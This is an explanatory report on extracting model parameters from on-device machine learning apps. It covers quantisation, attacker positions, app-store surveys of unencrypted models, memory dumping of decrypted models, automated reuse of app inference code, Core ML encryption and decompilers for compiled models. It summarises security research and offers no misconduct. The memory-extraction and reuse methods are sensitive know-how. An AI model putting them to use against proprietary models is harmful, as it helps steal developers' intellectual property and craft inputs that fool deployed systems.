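# Extracting Model Parameters from Machine Learning Applications on End Devices

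## What an on-device model consists of and where its parameters can be exposed

Model extraction means obtaining the parameters of a machine learning model, or a working substitute for the model, without its owner's permission. Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts so that the model does its task. The architecture consists of the model's layers, their types and sizes, and the connections between them. The parameters and architecture together determine what the model computes.

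Companies run many of their models in data centres, where outsiders normally see only the outputs. An on-device model is stored and runs on the user's phone, computer, camera or vehicle, so its parameters are in hardware that the model's owner does not control. Security researchers have read such parameters from app files, working memory and chips, and have tried to infer them from power use and electromagnetic radiation. These methods vary widely in how much effort they take and how much of the model they recover.

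### Parameters, architecture and quantisation

A toy network is enough to show the parts. Suppose a doorbell camera turns two measurements, brightness x₁ and motion x₂, into a score y for "someone is at the door". The network has two intermediate units, or neurons, h₁ and h₂:

h₁ = max(0, 0.5x₁ + 1.27x₂ − 0.2)

h₂ = max(0, −0.734x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.4)

y = 0.9h₁ − 0.6h₂ + 0.05

The nine decimal numbers are the parameters. Six are weights, which multiply the values passed along the connections, and three are biases, which are added to the sums. The architecture consists of the two inputs, two neurons, one output, the connections between them, and the ReLU function, max(0, ·), which turns negative sums into zero. For brightness 0.4 and motion 0.8, the neurons output 1.016 and 0.346, and the score is 0.757. The same architecture might detect rain if it had nine different parameters.

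Training usually uses 16 or 32 bits per number. Quantisation replaces these numbers with small integers so the model takes less storage and runs faster. For LiteRT, Google's software for running models on devices, the *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* gives this rule: real value = (integer − zero point) × scale. For weights, the zero point is 0 and the integers run from −127 to 127. The largest of the four first-layer weights above is 1.27, so a scale of 0.01 fits, and the four become 50, 127, −73 and 30. Rounding −0.734 to −0.73 changes the score from 0.757 to 0.756. Real models often have a separate scale for each slice of a layer, and an attacker needs the scales as well as the integers.

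The lost digit stays with the developer. No attack on the device can bring it back, because the device never had it.

### Why models run locally, and how large they are

Developers accept this exposure for three main reasons: personal data can stay on the device, answers come without a round trip to a server, and the feature works without a network connection. *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a survey of extraction from devices, gives the example of cars, which must recognise pedestrians in real time. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) points out that rules can also forbid sending health and financial data to an outside server.

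On-device models are now very common. Google's *Build once, run everywhere* counts more than 250,000 applications that use LiteRT. Classifiers such as MobileNetV2, the sample model in Google's LiteRT documentation, are among the smallest models. MobileNetV2 sorts pictures into 1,000 classes with about 3.5 million parameters, which take 14 megabytes at 32 bits each and 3.5 megabytes at 8 bits. The small language models that the *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) compares on a tablet need files of 162 to 340 megabytes at 4 bits per parameter. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of putting language models into a mobile game, lists four larger candidates, of 1.6 to 3.9 gigabytes, that the team never tried because each download would have taken 10 to 30 minutes.

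In June 2026, Apple described two on-device models. One has 3 billion parameters and uses all of them for every request, while the other has 20 billion and activates between 1 and 4 billion at a time. Three months later, Qualcomm presented a phone chip for 30-billion-parameter models that also use only some of their parameters for each request but stay entirely on the device, according to HotHardware's *Qualcomm’s NPU Upgrade Unlocks Massive 30B Parameter AI Models For Next-Gen Phones*.

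Although these models are large for a phone, their files are small enough to copy quickly. Three billion parameters at 4 bits each take up 1.5 gigabytes, plus a little for the quantization scales. A cable that carries 100 megabytes per second moves that in 15 seconds, and a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second takes ten minutes. Twenty billion parameters at the same precision would take up 10 gigabytes, which the cable moves in under two minutes. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that sending a large model's weights out of a data centre over the network would take months, which an attacker could cut to days by compressing them 16 to 100 times. With an on-device model, the developer has already delivered the parameters to the attacker's hardware, so the attacker only has to read them.

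### From file to arithmetic

The four integers 50, 127, −73 and 30 pass through four stages between the developer and the model's answer, and what can be read depends on the stage.

**The file.** The developer first converts the trained model into a format that the device's runtime, the software that executes models, can load. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on phones, names three common formats: .tflite for LiteRT, .mlmodel for Apple's Core ML and .pte for ExecuTorch. The file contains the model's architecture and parameters, the shapes of its inputs and outputs, and often a list of labels or a vocabulary. On Android, the developer can put it in the app's assets folder, so everyone who installs the app receives it. Makers of cameras and other appliances can build it into the firmware. Chrome downloads its language model, Gemini Nano, only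 when a website or feature first needs it, and picks a variant of about 2 or 4 billion parameters to suit the computer's graphics processor (Google, *Understand built-in model management in Chrome*, 2025). Chrome saves the model on the user's disk as weights.bin. The installed size is about 4 gigabytes, according to Android Authority's *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* (2026).

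If the file is in plain form, an attacker finds the four integers alongside their scale and a description of their layer, which completes the extraction. If the file is encrypted, the attacker learns only its length, which limits how many parameters there can be, and perhaps the name of the framework that the app uses. Some developers instead compile the model into machine code. The integers are then stored without labels among the program's data, and the attacker has to work out which belong to which layer.

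**The buffer in memory.** When the app needs an answer, the runtime loads the model into working memory, and the app or the runtime decrypts it if necessary. Ordinary processors cannot multiply encrypted numbers, so 50, 127, −73 and 30 have to appear unencrypted in memory, however well the developer encrypted the file. Nayan and colleagues describe this as the assumption behind attacks on memory. A trusted execution environment, a part of the processor meant to keep data secret even from the operating system, restricts access to the buffer but does not remove it. Apple's 20-billion-parameter model is a partial exception because the full model stays in flash storage, and the runtime moves only a shared core and the parts that suit the current request into memory. One snapshot of memory would therefore miss most of the parameters.

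**The bus.** Many devices run a model's arithmetic on an accelerator, a chip or part of a chip built to do this quickly, such as a graphics processor (GPU) or neural processing unit (NPU). The accelerator's own memory is far too small for a language model, so the parameters travel to it from main memory over a set of electrical lines called a bus. A 3-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters must transfer about 1.5 gigabytes of them for every token, or word fragment, that it generates. Someone with a probe on these lines could record the four integers as they pass, unless the hardware encrypts the traffic. Even with encryption, the addresses, amounts and timing of the transfers can reveal where one layer ends and how large the next one is.

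**The arithmetic.** The accelerator multiplies each weight by an input and adds the product to a running sum. Suppose the inputs 0.4 and 0.8 are represented as the integers 4 and 8. With weights of 50 and 127, the first neuron's sum goes from 0 to 50 × 4 = 200, then to 200 + 127 × 8 = 1,216. In binary, two bits change between 200 and 1,216, and each change draws a little current. If the second weight were 126, the sum would reach 1,208 and four bits would change. An observer at this stage can't see the parameter itself and can only measure a faint physical signal that depends on it, mixed with the effects of everything else the chip is doing. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) uses this count of flipped bits as one of two standard models of what leaks; the other is the number of bits set to one. The duration of each layer and its use of shared caches also leak,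 but they mostly reveal the architecture.

### Three positions for an attacker

Who can make these observations depends on the attacker's relation to the device.

| | File | Memory | Bus | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the device | Copies it from the app or from storage | Watches the app run and reads its buffers | Has little access without extra equipment | Can time the model and read the device's own power sensors |
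| Another program on the device | Needs a flaw in the system or a carelessly placed file | Needs a flaw in the system, a driver or the memory itself | Notices delays when both compete for memory | Measures timing and traces in shared caches |
| Someone with laboratory access | Reads the storage chip | Reads the memory chips | Attaches probes to the lines | Records power use and radiation |

The device's owner is ordinarily the person best placed to extract the parameters. Owners can install the app, remove the operating system's restrictions (jailbreaking) and inspect whatever runs, all without breaking into anyone else's property. *TZ-LLM* (2025), a proposal for protecting language models on phones, cites jailbreaking as the reason parameters stored there are at risk. Every customer normally receives the same parameters, so one owner who extracts them can expose the model everywhere. Owners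 can also query the model as often as they like, much as customers of a hosted model can.

A second app or a web page has no permission to read another program's model, so it needs either a flaw to exploit or a side channel, which leaks information through timing, power use, radiation or shared hardware rather than through intended outputs. Huang and colleagues judge that observing a model on one's own prepared device is realistic, whereas doing so during another user's live session requires much stronger assumptions. Few people would go to that trouble for a model they could install themselves. Such attacks matter for models that exist only on other people's machines, such as a factory's inspection system or an assistant that a company has tuned for its own staff.

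Laboratory access means being able to open the case, attach instruments and, if necessary, remove chips. The person doing this often owns the device too, but has equipment that an ordinary owner lacks. That equipment is useful when the software doesn't give the owner access, as with a locked camera or a car's control unit. Tsiatsikas and colleagues treat physical access and privileged software access as equally serious in one respect, since either can let an attacker copy the complete model from storage.

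### Three degrees of success

An attacker who learns the **architecture only** has the toy network with nine blanks in place of its parameters. Nayan and colleagues list several attacks through processor caches that recover only the architecture. The architecture can still be valuable. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) note in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* that searching for a good architecture and training settings often costs more than the final training run. Many apps use a published architecture, and learning it is then worth little by itself, but attackers usually need it before they can infer the parameters from physical signals.

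A **functional copy** behaves nearly like the original although its parameters differ. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish between a copy's accuracy, which is how often it gets the task right, and its fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the original, including on mistakes. If the doorbell mistakes a tree's shadow for a visitor, a copy with high fidelity makes the same mistake, but a copy with high accuracy may not. A thief who wants a product to sell needs accuracy, while someone who wants to prepare inputs that fool the original needs fidelity.

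A copy can agree with the original on every possible input and still have different parameters. In the toy network, doubling the first neuron's weights and bias to 1.0, 2.54 and −0.4 and halving its output weight to 0.45 leaves every score unchanged, as does swapping the two neurons. An attacker therefore cannot identify the original parameters from inputs and outputs alone, however many queries they make. Jagielski and colleagues also show that deciding whether two known networks compute the same function is NP-hard, so nobody has an efficient method for all cases. In practice, researchers measure agreement on a set of test inputs, and a claim to have made a functional copy depends on the quality of that set.

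**Exact recovery** means that every parameter equals the stored original, which for a quantised model means the integers and scales on the device. Copying a plain file or a complete buffer gives exact recovery automatically, but parameters inferred from physical signals can contain errors. An attacker may not need exact values. One wrong digit makes a cryptographic key useless, but a weight of 126 instead of 127 changes the doorbell's score only from 0.756 to 0.748. Qaiss and colleagues judge that an approximate model is often enough for an attacker.

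### Which models hold a secret

Extracting a model's parameters does not harm an owner who has already published them. Google offers its Gemma 4 models under an open licence, so extracting one from a phone yields only what anyone can download. If a company trained a model itself and never released it, all the parameters are secret. *TZ-LLM* states that developing such a language model may cost millions of dollars.

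Many models on devices are only partly public. Google uses Gemma 4 as the base for the next version of Gemini Nano, whose earlier versions had reached more than 140 million devices by April 2026. Gemma 4 is public, but Google can keep its changes to it private. Such changes can fit in very small files. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Chrome uses to specialise Gemini Nano for tasks such as proofreading, leaves a large table of weights unchanged and adds the product of two narrow tables to it. For a table of 2,048 by 2,048 weights, or about 4.2 million numbers, two tables of width 16 add 65,536 numbers, or 1.6 per cent. If the base model is public, an attacker needs to extract only these added numbers to obtain the adapted model.

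The same holds for ordinary classifiers. Huang and colleagues describe widespread reuse of public models in mobile apps, sometimes after further training on the developer's own data and sometimes almost unchanged. A readable model file in an app may therefore contain a valuable proprietary model or one that anyone can download for free, and the file format alone does not show which.

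## Surveys of published apps: how many models can be read from the app's files

Anyone can download an app and inspect its files, so researchers can count readable models across a whole app store. They use static analysis, examining the files without running the app. The surveys that checked whether models were protected found readable models in a large share of the apps that used machine learning, but their data are several years old.

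### How a survey works

Surveys of published apps start by collecting apps in bulk. *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) used the 500 most downloaded free apps in each of Google Play's 33 categories. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used apps from AndroZoo, a research archive of more than 19 million Android apps. An Android app is a zip archive, so a script can unpack it into code, libraries and data files.

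The script then looks for signs of machine learning. Most developers use an existing framework such as TensorFlow, whose library contains recognisable function names. Xu and colleagues searched for these names, and for general terms such as "convolution" to catch software they did not know.

Finding the model itself is harder. Some model files have a standard suffix such as .tflite, but Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) checked 100 machine learning apps by hand for *Mind Your Weight(s)* and found that 24 followed no clear naming convention. The most common suffix in their collection was .bin, which can hold any kind of data. Their program, ModelXRay, therefore also looks at folder names. It accepts a file only if it is larger than 8 kilobytes, has no implausible suffix such as .jpg, and comes from an app with a machine learning library.

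The last step is to test whether the file is readable. *Smart at what cost?* (Almeida, Laskaridis and colleagues, 2021) looked for the identifying bytes that each framework writes into its model files. *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) loaded every model and ran it on random data. A file that fails such a test may be encrypted, but it may also be in an unfamiliar format or not be a model.

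ModelXRay uses entropy to pick out the encrypted files. Entropy measures how evenly a file uses the 256 possible byte values:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of bytes that have the value i. A file that uses only two values, equally often, scores 1, and a file that uses all 256 equally often scores 8. Good encryption produces output that looks random, so encrypted files score almost 8. Unencrypted model files in one Chinese app store typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. Compression also raises entropy, so ModelXRay rules out compressed files by their type.

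Sun and colleagues set the threshold for encryption at 7.99, the average for the encrypted files they sampled, so some encrypted files probably fall just below it and count as unprotected. In a test with 219 machine learning apps and 219 others, ModelXRay missed 30 of the machine learning apps, or 14 per cent. The paper gives 6.8 per cent, which is 30 out of all 438 apps. Of 100 apps ModelXRay flagged in the main collection, 3 were false alarms.

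### Android apps from 2018 to 2022

| Survey | Store and date of the apps | Apps examined | Apps with machine learning | Readable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Google Play, September 2018 | 16,500 | 211 | 97 of 120 models checked |
| Sun and colleagues | Google Play and two Chinese stores, before mid-2020 | 46,753 | 1,468 | All models in 602 apps |
| Almeida and colleagues | Google Play, April 2021 | 16,653 | 377 | 1,666 models in 342 apps |
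| Zhou and colleagues | Google Play, 2021–2022 | 173,905 | 674 (TensorFlow only) | 244 models |
| Hu and colleagues | Apple's App Store, up to September 2022 | 2,907 | 334 | 1,883 models, over a third of them in Apple's own format |

The 211 apps that Xu and colleagues found accounted for 1.3 per cent of their sample but 11.9 per cent of its downloads. Of the 120 models whose protection they could determine, 23 were encrypted. Another 24 were obfuscated, meaning the developer had removed meaningful text such as layer names but left the parameters in place. The other 73 had neither protection.

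Xu and colleagues found readable parameters in 81 per cent of the models they checked, but those models came from only 71 of the 211 apps. They could not extract models from the other 140, where the developer may have hidden the model well or the app may have downloaded it later. They also counted a model as encrypted if its developer had changed the format to one the framework could not parse, so some of the 23 models they counted as encrypted may not have been.

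Sun and colleagues produced the most quoted figure, that 41 per cent of machine learning apps do not protect their models at all. *NeuroDeX* (2025), a paper on recovering models from compiled code, still cites it. The share of machine learning apps with no encrypted model was 74 per cent on Google Play (131 of 178), 41 per cent in Tencent My App and 34 per cent in 360 Mobile Assistant. The two Chinese stores supplied 88 per cent of the machine learning apps, so the overall figure mostly describes them.

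Much of the difference between the stores comes from a few vendors whose encrypted models appear in hundreds of Chinese apps, rather than from greater caution among Chinese developers. Many of these developers bought ready-made face recognition models from companies such as SenseTime. More than 79 per cent of the apps that used SenseTime's framework had encrypted models, compared with about 20 per cent of those that used TensorFlow. If each distinct model counts only once, the stores are nearly equal: 26 per cent of the models in the Chinese apps were encrypted, and 23 per cent of those on Google Play.

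The 41 per cent also excludes apps that encrypted one model and left others readable. Sun and colleagues found 6,522 model files, of which 4,254 (65 per cent) were unencrypted, although the paper prints 77 per cent beside these numbers. Almeida and colleagues could read at least one model in 91 per cent of the Google Play apps with machine learning libraries. This is compatible with the 74 per cent for the same store, because an app with both encrypted and readable models counts towards the 91 per cent but not the 74 per cent.

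Later reviews misreport some of these numbers. Nayan and colleagues, for example, say that Xu extracted 211 models, but 211 is the number of apps, and the original paper reports 176 extracted models. They also give the highest unprotected share in any store as 76 per cent, but it is 74 per cent when calculated from Sun's figures.

Zhou and colleagues wanted real models to test a file converter, not to measure protection, and searched only for TensorFlow. They found its code in 674 apps, 0.4 per cent of those they searched, and obtained .tflite files from 244 of them. The other 430 may have encrypted their models, used another file suffix, downloaded the models later or included a library they never called.

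A .tflite model can produce answers, but its framework does not calculate gradients, the derivatives that an attacker needs to train the model further. Existing tools could convert only 16 of the 244 models to a form that supports this training. Zhou and colleagues dealt with the causes of failure, and their converter then worked on 92.6 per cent of the models, in most cases with outputs almost identical to the original's. An attacker who copies a plain model file can therefore usually adapt the model as well as run it. *NeuroDeX* also cites DeMistify, a 2024 tool that extracts and reuses models from apps, and that successfully ran 82.73 per cent of the models.

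### The first survey of iPhone apps

Hu and colleagues were the first to survey the models in iPhone apps, and they finished collecting them in September 2022. Apple does not distribute app files to third parties, so they wrote scripts that logged in with an Apple account and imitated a person downloading free apps. Apple's framework, Core ML, was a second obstacle because it is not open source. Hu and colleagues could see the structure of a Core ML model but treated its parameters as inaccessible.

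The survey found models in 334 of 2,907 iPhone apps, but this is not a rate for the whole store, because the researchers deliberately added apps that were likely to contain models, including 390 whose Android versions did. Among the 2,312 top free apps, which they had not selected this way, 190 (8 per cent) contained models. The researchers also discarded every file that would not run, which would have removed encrypted models, so the survey cannot show what share of models in iPhone apps were protected.

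Core ML, Apple's format, accounted for 37 per cent of the models whose framework Hu and colleagues confirmed. TensorFlow and its mobile version made up another 42 per cent, and those models use the same formats as on Android. Hu and colleagues also matched 332 of the iPhone models to identical ones in the Android version of the same app. In 62 of these cases, the developer had used Core ML on the iPhone but an ordinary .tflite file on Android, so an attacker could read the parameters from the Android file instead.

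### One model in many apps

To find copies, researchers compute each file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. Of the 1,666 models that Almeida and colleagues collected, only 318 were distinct, so each appeared about five times on average. Many were models that anyone could download for free. FSSD, which detects objects, appeared even in some of Google's own apps. A common source is TensorFlow Hub, Google's public collection of models, according to *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025).

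Hashing whole files understates this reuse, because even slight retraining produces a new hash, so Almeida and colleagues also compared the models layer by layer. About 9 per cent of the distinct models shared at least a fifth of their weights with another model, and 4.2 per cent differed from another in at most three layers. In those cases, the developer had probably retrained only the last layers of an existing model.

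Encrypted models are also shared between apps, and Sun and colleagues found that only 22 per cent of them were unique to one app. The most widespread was a SenseTime model, found in 81 apps, that checks whether the camera is seeing a live person or, for example, a photograph. A vendor with many customers would legitimately produce this pattern, but anyone who extracts the model from one of those apps has the model that all 81 depend on.

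Shared licences are more suspicious. An app that uses a vendor's model often contains a licence file, which the vendor's software checks before it decrypts the model. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases in which apps from different companies contained the same licence, including one licence shared by 12 companies, and considered illegal use likely. Copying a licence could save a company a lot of money. Face++, another Chinese vendor, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that works offline, and a vendor cannot count the devices that use such a licence. But apps could also contain the same licence because their companies are related or hired the same contractor, so a matching model or licence file does not show how a company got it.

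### What the counts miss

The newest apps in these surveys date from 2022, and the figures on encryption are older. Sun and colleagues presented their paper in August 2021 without giving a collection date, but Almeida and colleagues infer a date no later than June 2020. The much-quoted 41 per cent is therefore more than six years old. *LLMs in Mobile Apps* (2025) covers a more recent collection of 149 Android apps from GitHub that use a language model. It examines how developers integrate and maintain these models, but it cannot replace a survey of an app store because it includes only open-source apps.

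The old surveys, if repeated today, would probably miss most language models. Google Play limited the main app package to 100 megabytes in 2021, and even the small language models described earlier need files of at least 162 megabytes, so an app normally has to download such a model after installation or use one that the operating system or browser provides, such as Gemini Nano.

Models downloaded after installation already affected the older counts. Sun and colleagues found 109 apps, 45 of them on Google Play, that had a machine learning library but no model, and concluded that these apps fetched their models when they ran. Including those 45 lowers the share of Google Play apps whose package contained only unprotected models from 74 to 59 per cent. The downloaded models are still not safe, because they end up in the device's storage, which the surveys did not examine.

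The surveys also measure only how many files a thief could read. Their nearest evidence that anyone has taken anything is the matching licences. Many of the readable files are probably public models. Hu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that over 60 per cent of the models in commercial apps are similar in structure to a public model in TensorFlow Hub. That finding doesn't cover parameters, and none of the surveys counted the models that were both readable and private.

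The readable models are probably less valuable on average than the encrypted ones, since vendors whose business is selling models have the strongest reason to encrypt them. But some companies had left models unprotected without realising the risk. Sun and colleagues contacted 12 major vendors whose models had leaked, and five replied. One had shipped its models unencrypted without knowing that they could leak, and another had not understood the consequences of a leak.

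## Running protected apps under observation to recover their models

An encrypted model file is unreadable in storage, but an app has to decrypt it before an ordinary processor can use it. Whoever controls the device can therefore run the app and copy the decrypted model from memory. Researchers have recovered models from commercial apps this way, although it takes far more manual work than copying an unencrypted file.

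A readable copy of the model exists, but an attacker may not be able to find it. To look for it, the attacker needs enough control of the device to use instrumentation, which means running an app under observation to inspect its function calls and memory. An attacker can realistically get that control on their own phone. The app must also load the model while the attacker is watching. A camera app may load its face detector as soon as it opens, but a lender's app may load its model only after the customer has registered with a local phone number and bank account.

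The attacker must then recognise the model among the pictures, text and code that the app keeps in memory. The four first-layer weights of the doorbell network, 50, 127, −73 and 30, appear there as the bytes 50, 127, 183 and 30, because a computer stores −73 as 183. An attacker can identify these bytes as weights only from the data around them, such as the layer names and version markers that common model formats include.

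### Finding decrypted models in memory

Sun and colleagues found that 41 per cent of machine learning apps left their models unprotected. To test the apps that did use encryption, they built a second program, ModelXtractor, and kept it simple to represent an attacker with some knowledge but no exceptional skill. ModelXtractor uses a widely available instrumentation tool to monitor a running app as it reserves and releases blocks of memory called buffers.

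By default, ModelXtractor copies each large buffer just before the app releases it. The model is complete and decrypted by then, and apps have only a few functions for releasing memory, so these are easy to watch. If this fails, it can copy all of the app's reserved memory while the machine learning feature is running, or watch the functions that load or decrypt models.

The program then searches the copied buffers for text typical of model files. If the format is unknown, it looks for a buffer exactly as large as the encrypted file. Programmers usually reserve a buffer of that size, so it probably holds the decrypted model. A person still has to find where the model starts and check that standard software can read it.

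Sun and colleagues tried 82 apps. They chose 23 at random from those on Google Play that seemed to have encrypted models, and selected 59 from Chinese stores, giving priority to widely used models. They started the machine learning feature in 29 apps and extracted models from 18. The paper gives the success rate as 66 per cent, and its abstract applies this to protected apps in general. But 18 is 62 per cent of 29, and only 22 per cent of the 82 apps they tried.

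Many other apps use the extracted models, because vendors sell the same model to many developers. Sun and colleagues count 347 apps that use the same models with the same protection. They say this is 43 per cent of all apps with protected models, but it is 40 per cent of the 866 such apps they report. They also describe the 18 models as unique, but their detailed list has only 15 entries because it leaves out apps that yielded a model already listed.

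The default method was enough for 12 of those 15 apps because they released the buffer holding the decrypted model without erasing it first. Erasing it would have defeated the default method, but not the alternatives that copy the model while it is loading or in use.

Some developers had taken more trouble, without success:

- One app encrypted both its model and the code that ran it. The default method failed, but the researchers found the model in a copy of the app's whole memory.
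- A lending app encrypted its models individually, packed them into an archive and encrypted that too. ModelXtractor captured both the decrypted archive and the decrypted models.
- A malware detector left its model readable but encrypted the list of more than 1,000 features that the model expects as input. The researchers recovered the list by watching the decryption functions.

When Sun and colleagues told vendors about the leaks, two replied that they had no practical way to protect their models. One was waiting for hardware that could do it.

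### Where the app gets its key

Apps usually encrypt models with the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. AES is fast enough for small models. Nayan and colleagues measured 0.02 seconds to decrypt a 1-megabyte file on a Pixel 6 phone. Getting the key to the app without exposing it to an attacker is harder.

The simplest solution is to put the key in the app package, but then anyone who downloads the app has both the encrypted model and its key. An attacker may be able to find both through static analysis, without running the app. Nayan and colleagues say that earlier work found keys or licences stored this way, and cite Sun and colleagues, but that paper describes the vendors' licence files discussed earlier. Although a licence is not itself a key, someone who copies it into another app can get the vendor's software to decrypt the model.

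A developer can instead have the app fetch the key from a server, so that the downloaded package is useless by itself. This protects the stored file, but not the model once the app has decrypted it. Samsung's Knox, for example, can encrypt models in several formats, but Nayan and colleagues note that these models work like any unencrypted model once the phone decrypts them in memory.

### Apple's encryption for Core ML

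Apple lets Core ML developers encrypt their models without storing the key in the app package. *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc* (Pastuszak, 2026) describes an attempt to trace this system. Apple's developer software compiles the model, encrypts it with a 128-bit AES key, and uploads the key to Apple's server. The phone downloads the key when the user first opens the app. FairPlay, Apple's copy-protection system, handles both the key and the decryption, and Apple has deliberately made its code hard to follow.

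Pastuszak, a security consultant, worked out how Apple lays out the encrypted file and how to decrypt it with the key, but could not obtain the key. The phone's request to Apple contains identifiers for the key, the model and the developer. Pastuszak could not analyze the code that builds this request or the code that retrieves the key once the phone has stored it.

Pastuszak then tried to use the model without decrypting the file. Pastuszak attached a debugger to the running app, found where Core ML receives an input and makes a prediction, and could then call the model with chosen inputs. Someone could use another company's encrypted model this way and train a functional copy on its outputs. But the original model still runs only inside the app, and its parameters remain hidden.

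This account comes from one researcher, who does not mention searching the app's memory for decrypted parameters. It is therefore good evidence that the key is hard to obtain, but not that the parameters are safe while the model is running.

Developers also have to choose to use the encryption. Pastuszak considers it feasible, with some reverse engineering, to copy an unencrypted Core ML model and get it working in another app on Apple's devices. In their survey of iPhone apps, Hu and colleagues had treated the parameters of Core ML models as inaccessible.

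### Reusing a service without opening its model

Calling a model through its own app also works on Android, and *DeMistify* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) automates it. One example is a finance app with more than 100,000 installations that lets customers log in with their face. The app checks a licence, loads the model, passes a photograph to a compiled library and receives the result. An attacker who took only the model file would have to decrypt it, work out its format and discover how to prepare the photograph. DeMistify instead finds the code in the app that already handles these steps and runs it in place.

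DeMistify first finds the library that runs the model by looking for text inside it, such as error messages. It then finds the functions that the rest of the app uses to call this library. Finally, it maps which parts of the app call one another and how often, and selects the cluster around those functions to determine how much of the surrounding code it needs.

Ren and colleagues call the functions at the edge of the cluster "boundary functions". These accept an ordinary input, such as a photograph, and return the model's result. DeMistify determines the order in which the app calls them and the values they require, then writes a script that calls them inside the installed app. This took 63 seconds per app on average.

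The app uses its own licence and decrypts its own model, so the attacker doesn't need the key or a recognisable file format. DeMistify can also bypass the screens that normally lead to the feature, which helps when the app requires a login or registration first.

Ren and colleagues started with 427,471 popular free apps that were on Google Play in September 2021. After checking the candidates by hand, they had 1,511 with a working machine learning feature. DeMistify successfully reused 1,250 of these (83 per cent), where success meant that the script returned the same result as the app itself.

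The success rate varied with how the app stored its model, from 92 per cent for the 1,025 apps with a custom format to 68 per cent for the 401 with plain files and 45 per cent for the 85 with encrypted files. The overall rate mostly reflects the apps with custom formats. These formats are no obstacle to the tool because it never reads the model file, and encryption should not be one either. Ren and colleagues do not explain the lower rate for encrypted models, but developers who encrypt their models may also protect the rest of the app better.

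DeMistify also assumes that the app package contains the model, and it cannot analyse apps that common tools fail to unpack. In a sample of 50 failures, two occurred because the researchers had no suitable input, such as an electrocardiogram.

A successful script gives the attacker the model's outputs, but not its parameters. Ren and colleagues showed how an attacker might use these outputs to train a substitute for a model that estimates whether a person is smiling. They then altered photographs to fool the substitute and tried them on the original. When the substitute was trained on 3,000 photographs, 11 per cent of the attacks also fooled the original. Training on 24,000 made the substitute more like the original and raised the share to 42 per cent.

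### Turning compiled models back into layers

Some apps contain no model file because the developer has compiled the model into machine code, which leaves the parameters unlabelled. Deep learning compilers such as TVM and Glow do this to make models run faster on a particular processor. An attacker may be able to run the compiled model without understanding it, but to retrain it or move it to other software, they need a decompiler that reconstructs the original layers.

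An ordinary decompiler translates machine code into a language such as C. For the doorbell network, it would produce loops that multiply, add and compare with zero. A decompiler for models must also recognise these loops as a layer of two neurons followed by ReLU, even if the compiler has merged the layer and ReLU into one function.

It also needs the order in which the compiler stored the weights. If it read the four integers as 50, −73, 127 and 30, the first neuron would have weights of 0.5 and −0.73. With brightness 0.4, motion 0.8 and the neuron's bias of −0.2, the sum would be 0.2 − 0.584 − 0.2 = −0.584, which ReLU turns into 0. The correct order gives 0.2 + 1.016 − 0.2 = 1.016.

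Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables*, solved these problems with a decompiler called BTD. It relies on the fact that a layer performs the same mathematical operation however the compiler has arranged the code. BTD works in three steps:

1. A trained classifier examines the machine code of each function and identifies its operator, meaning the kind of calculation it performs, such as ReLU or convolution.
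2. BTD runs the program and follows the data from one operator to the next, which reveals how they connect. Any valid input will do, even a meaningless picture.
3. For operators with parameters, BTD uses symbolic execution, which records the formula for a result instead of its value. In the doorbell network, it would record that the first neuron's sum is one stored number times the brightness plus another times the motion, plus a bias. The formula shows the layer's dimensions and where each weight is, so BTD can read the weights from memory in the right order.

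Another team developed DnD at about the same time. It can decompile models for several types of processor, whereas BTD handles only x86, the type common in personal computers and servers. Liu and colleagues say that DnD does not examine the effects of compiler optimisation in much depth. *NeuroDeX* (2025) says that DnD relies heavily on symbolic execution, which is slow and limits the size of the models it can handle.

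REDLC (2024) uses several neural networks to identify the operators and connections in models compiled with TVM. The NeuroDeX decompiler gives the code to a large language model, which recognises operators from what the code does. NeuroDeX then runs the program to recover the connections and weights. It supports TVM and Glow and works across processor types.

| Decompiler | Compiled models in the test | Result |
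|---|---|---|
| BTD (2022) | 65 programs from three compilers | Almost all behaved identically after recompilation |
| REDLC (2024) | 18 common models compiled with TVM | 99 per cent recovery |
| NeuroDeX (2025), without quantisation | 88 programs | 100 per cent inference accuracy after correction of errors |
| NeuroDeX (2025), with quantisation | 8 programs | 72 per cent average top-1 accuracy |

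BTD processed its 65 programs in 60 hours. For VGG, an image classifier with more than 100 million parameters, it recovered every parameter from the Glow version and got fewer than 0.1 per cent wrong in the TVM version. The figure for REDLC comes from the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, who do not specify whether it refers to operators, parameters or complete models.

NeuroDeX's 100 per cent probably means agreement with the original models, since ordinary image classifiers are never right every time. For quantised models, average top-1 accuracy, which counts only a model's first choice, fell to 72 per cent. The correct class was among the first five choices 86 per cent of the time. To recover these models, NeuroDeX must convert the stored integers back into decimal numbers, and it learns part of this conversion from a small amount of training data. The result is a functional copy, not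 an exact one. This weakness matters for attacks on phones, where developers often quantise models.

*NeuroDeX* also questions how well BTD would work on unfamiliar programs. BTD needs a separately trained classifier for each compiler version, and 57.9 per cent of its TVM training data and 18.3 per cent of its Glow training data also appeared in its test data. *NeuroDeX* reports that, once the data were properly separated, BTD's classifier often failed on other compiler versions and made too many mistakes even on the version it was trained on. This criticism comes from the developers of a competing tool, but the overlap gives good reason to doubt BTD's original results for recognising operators.

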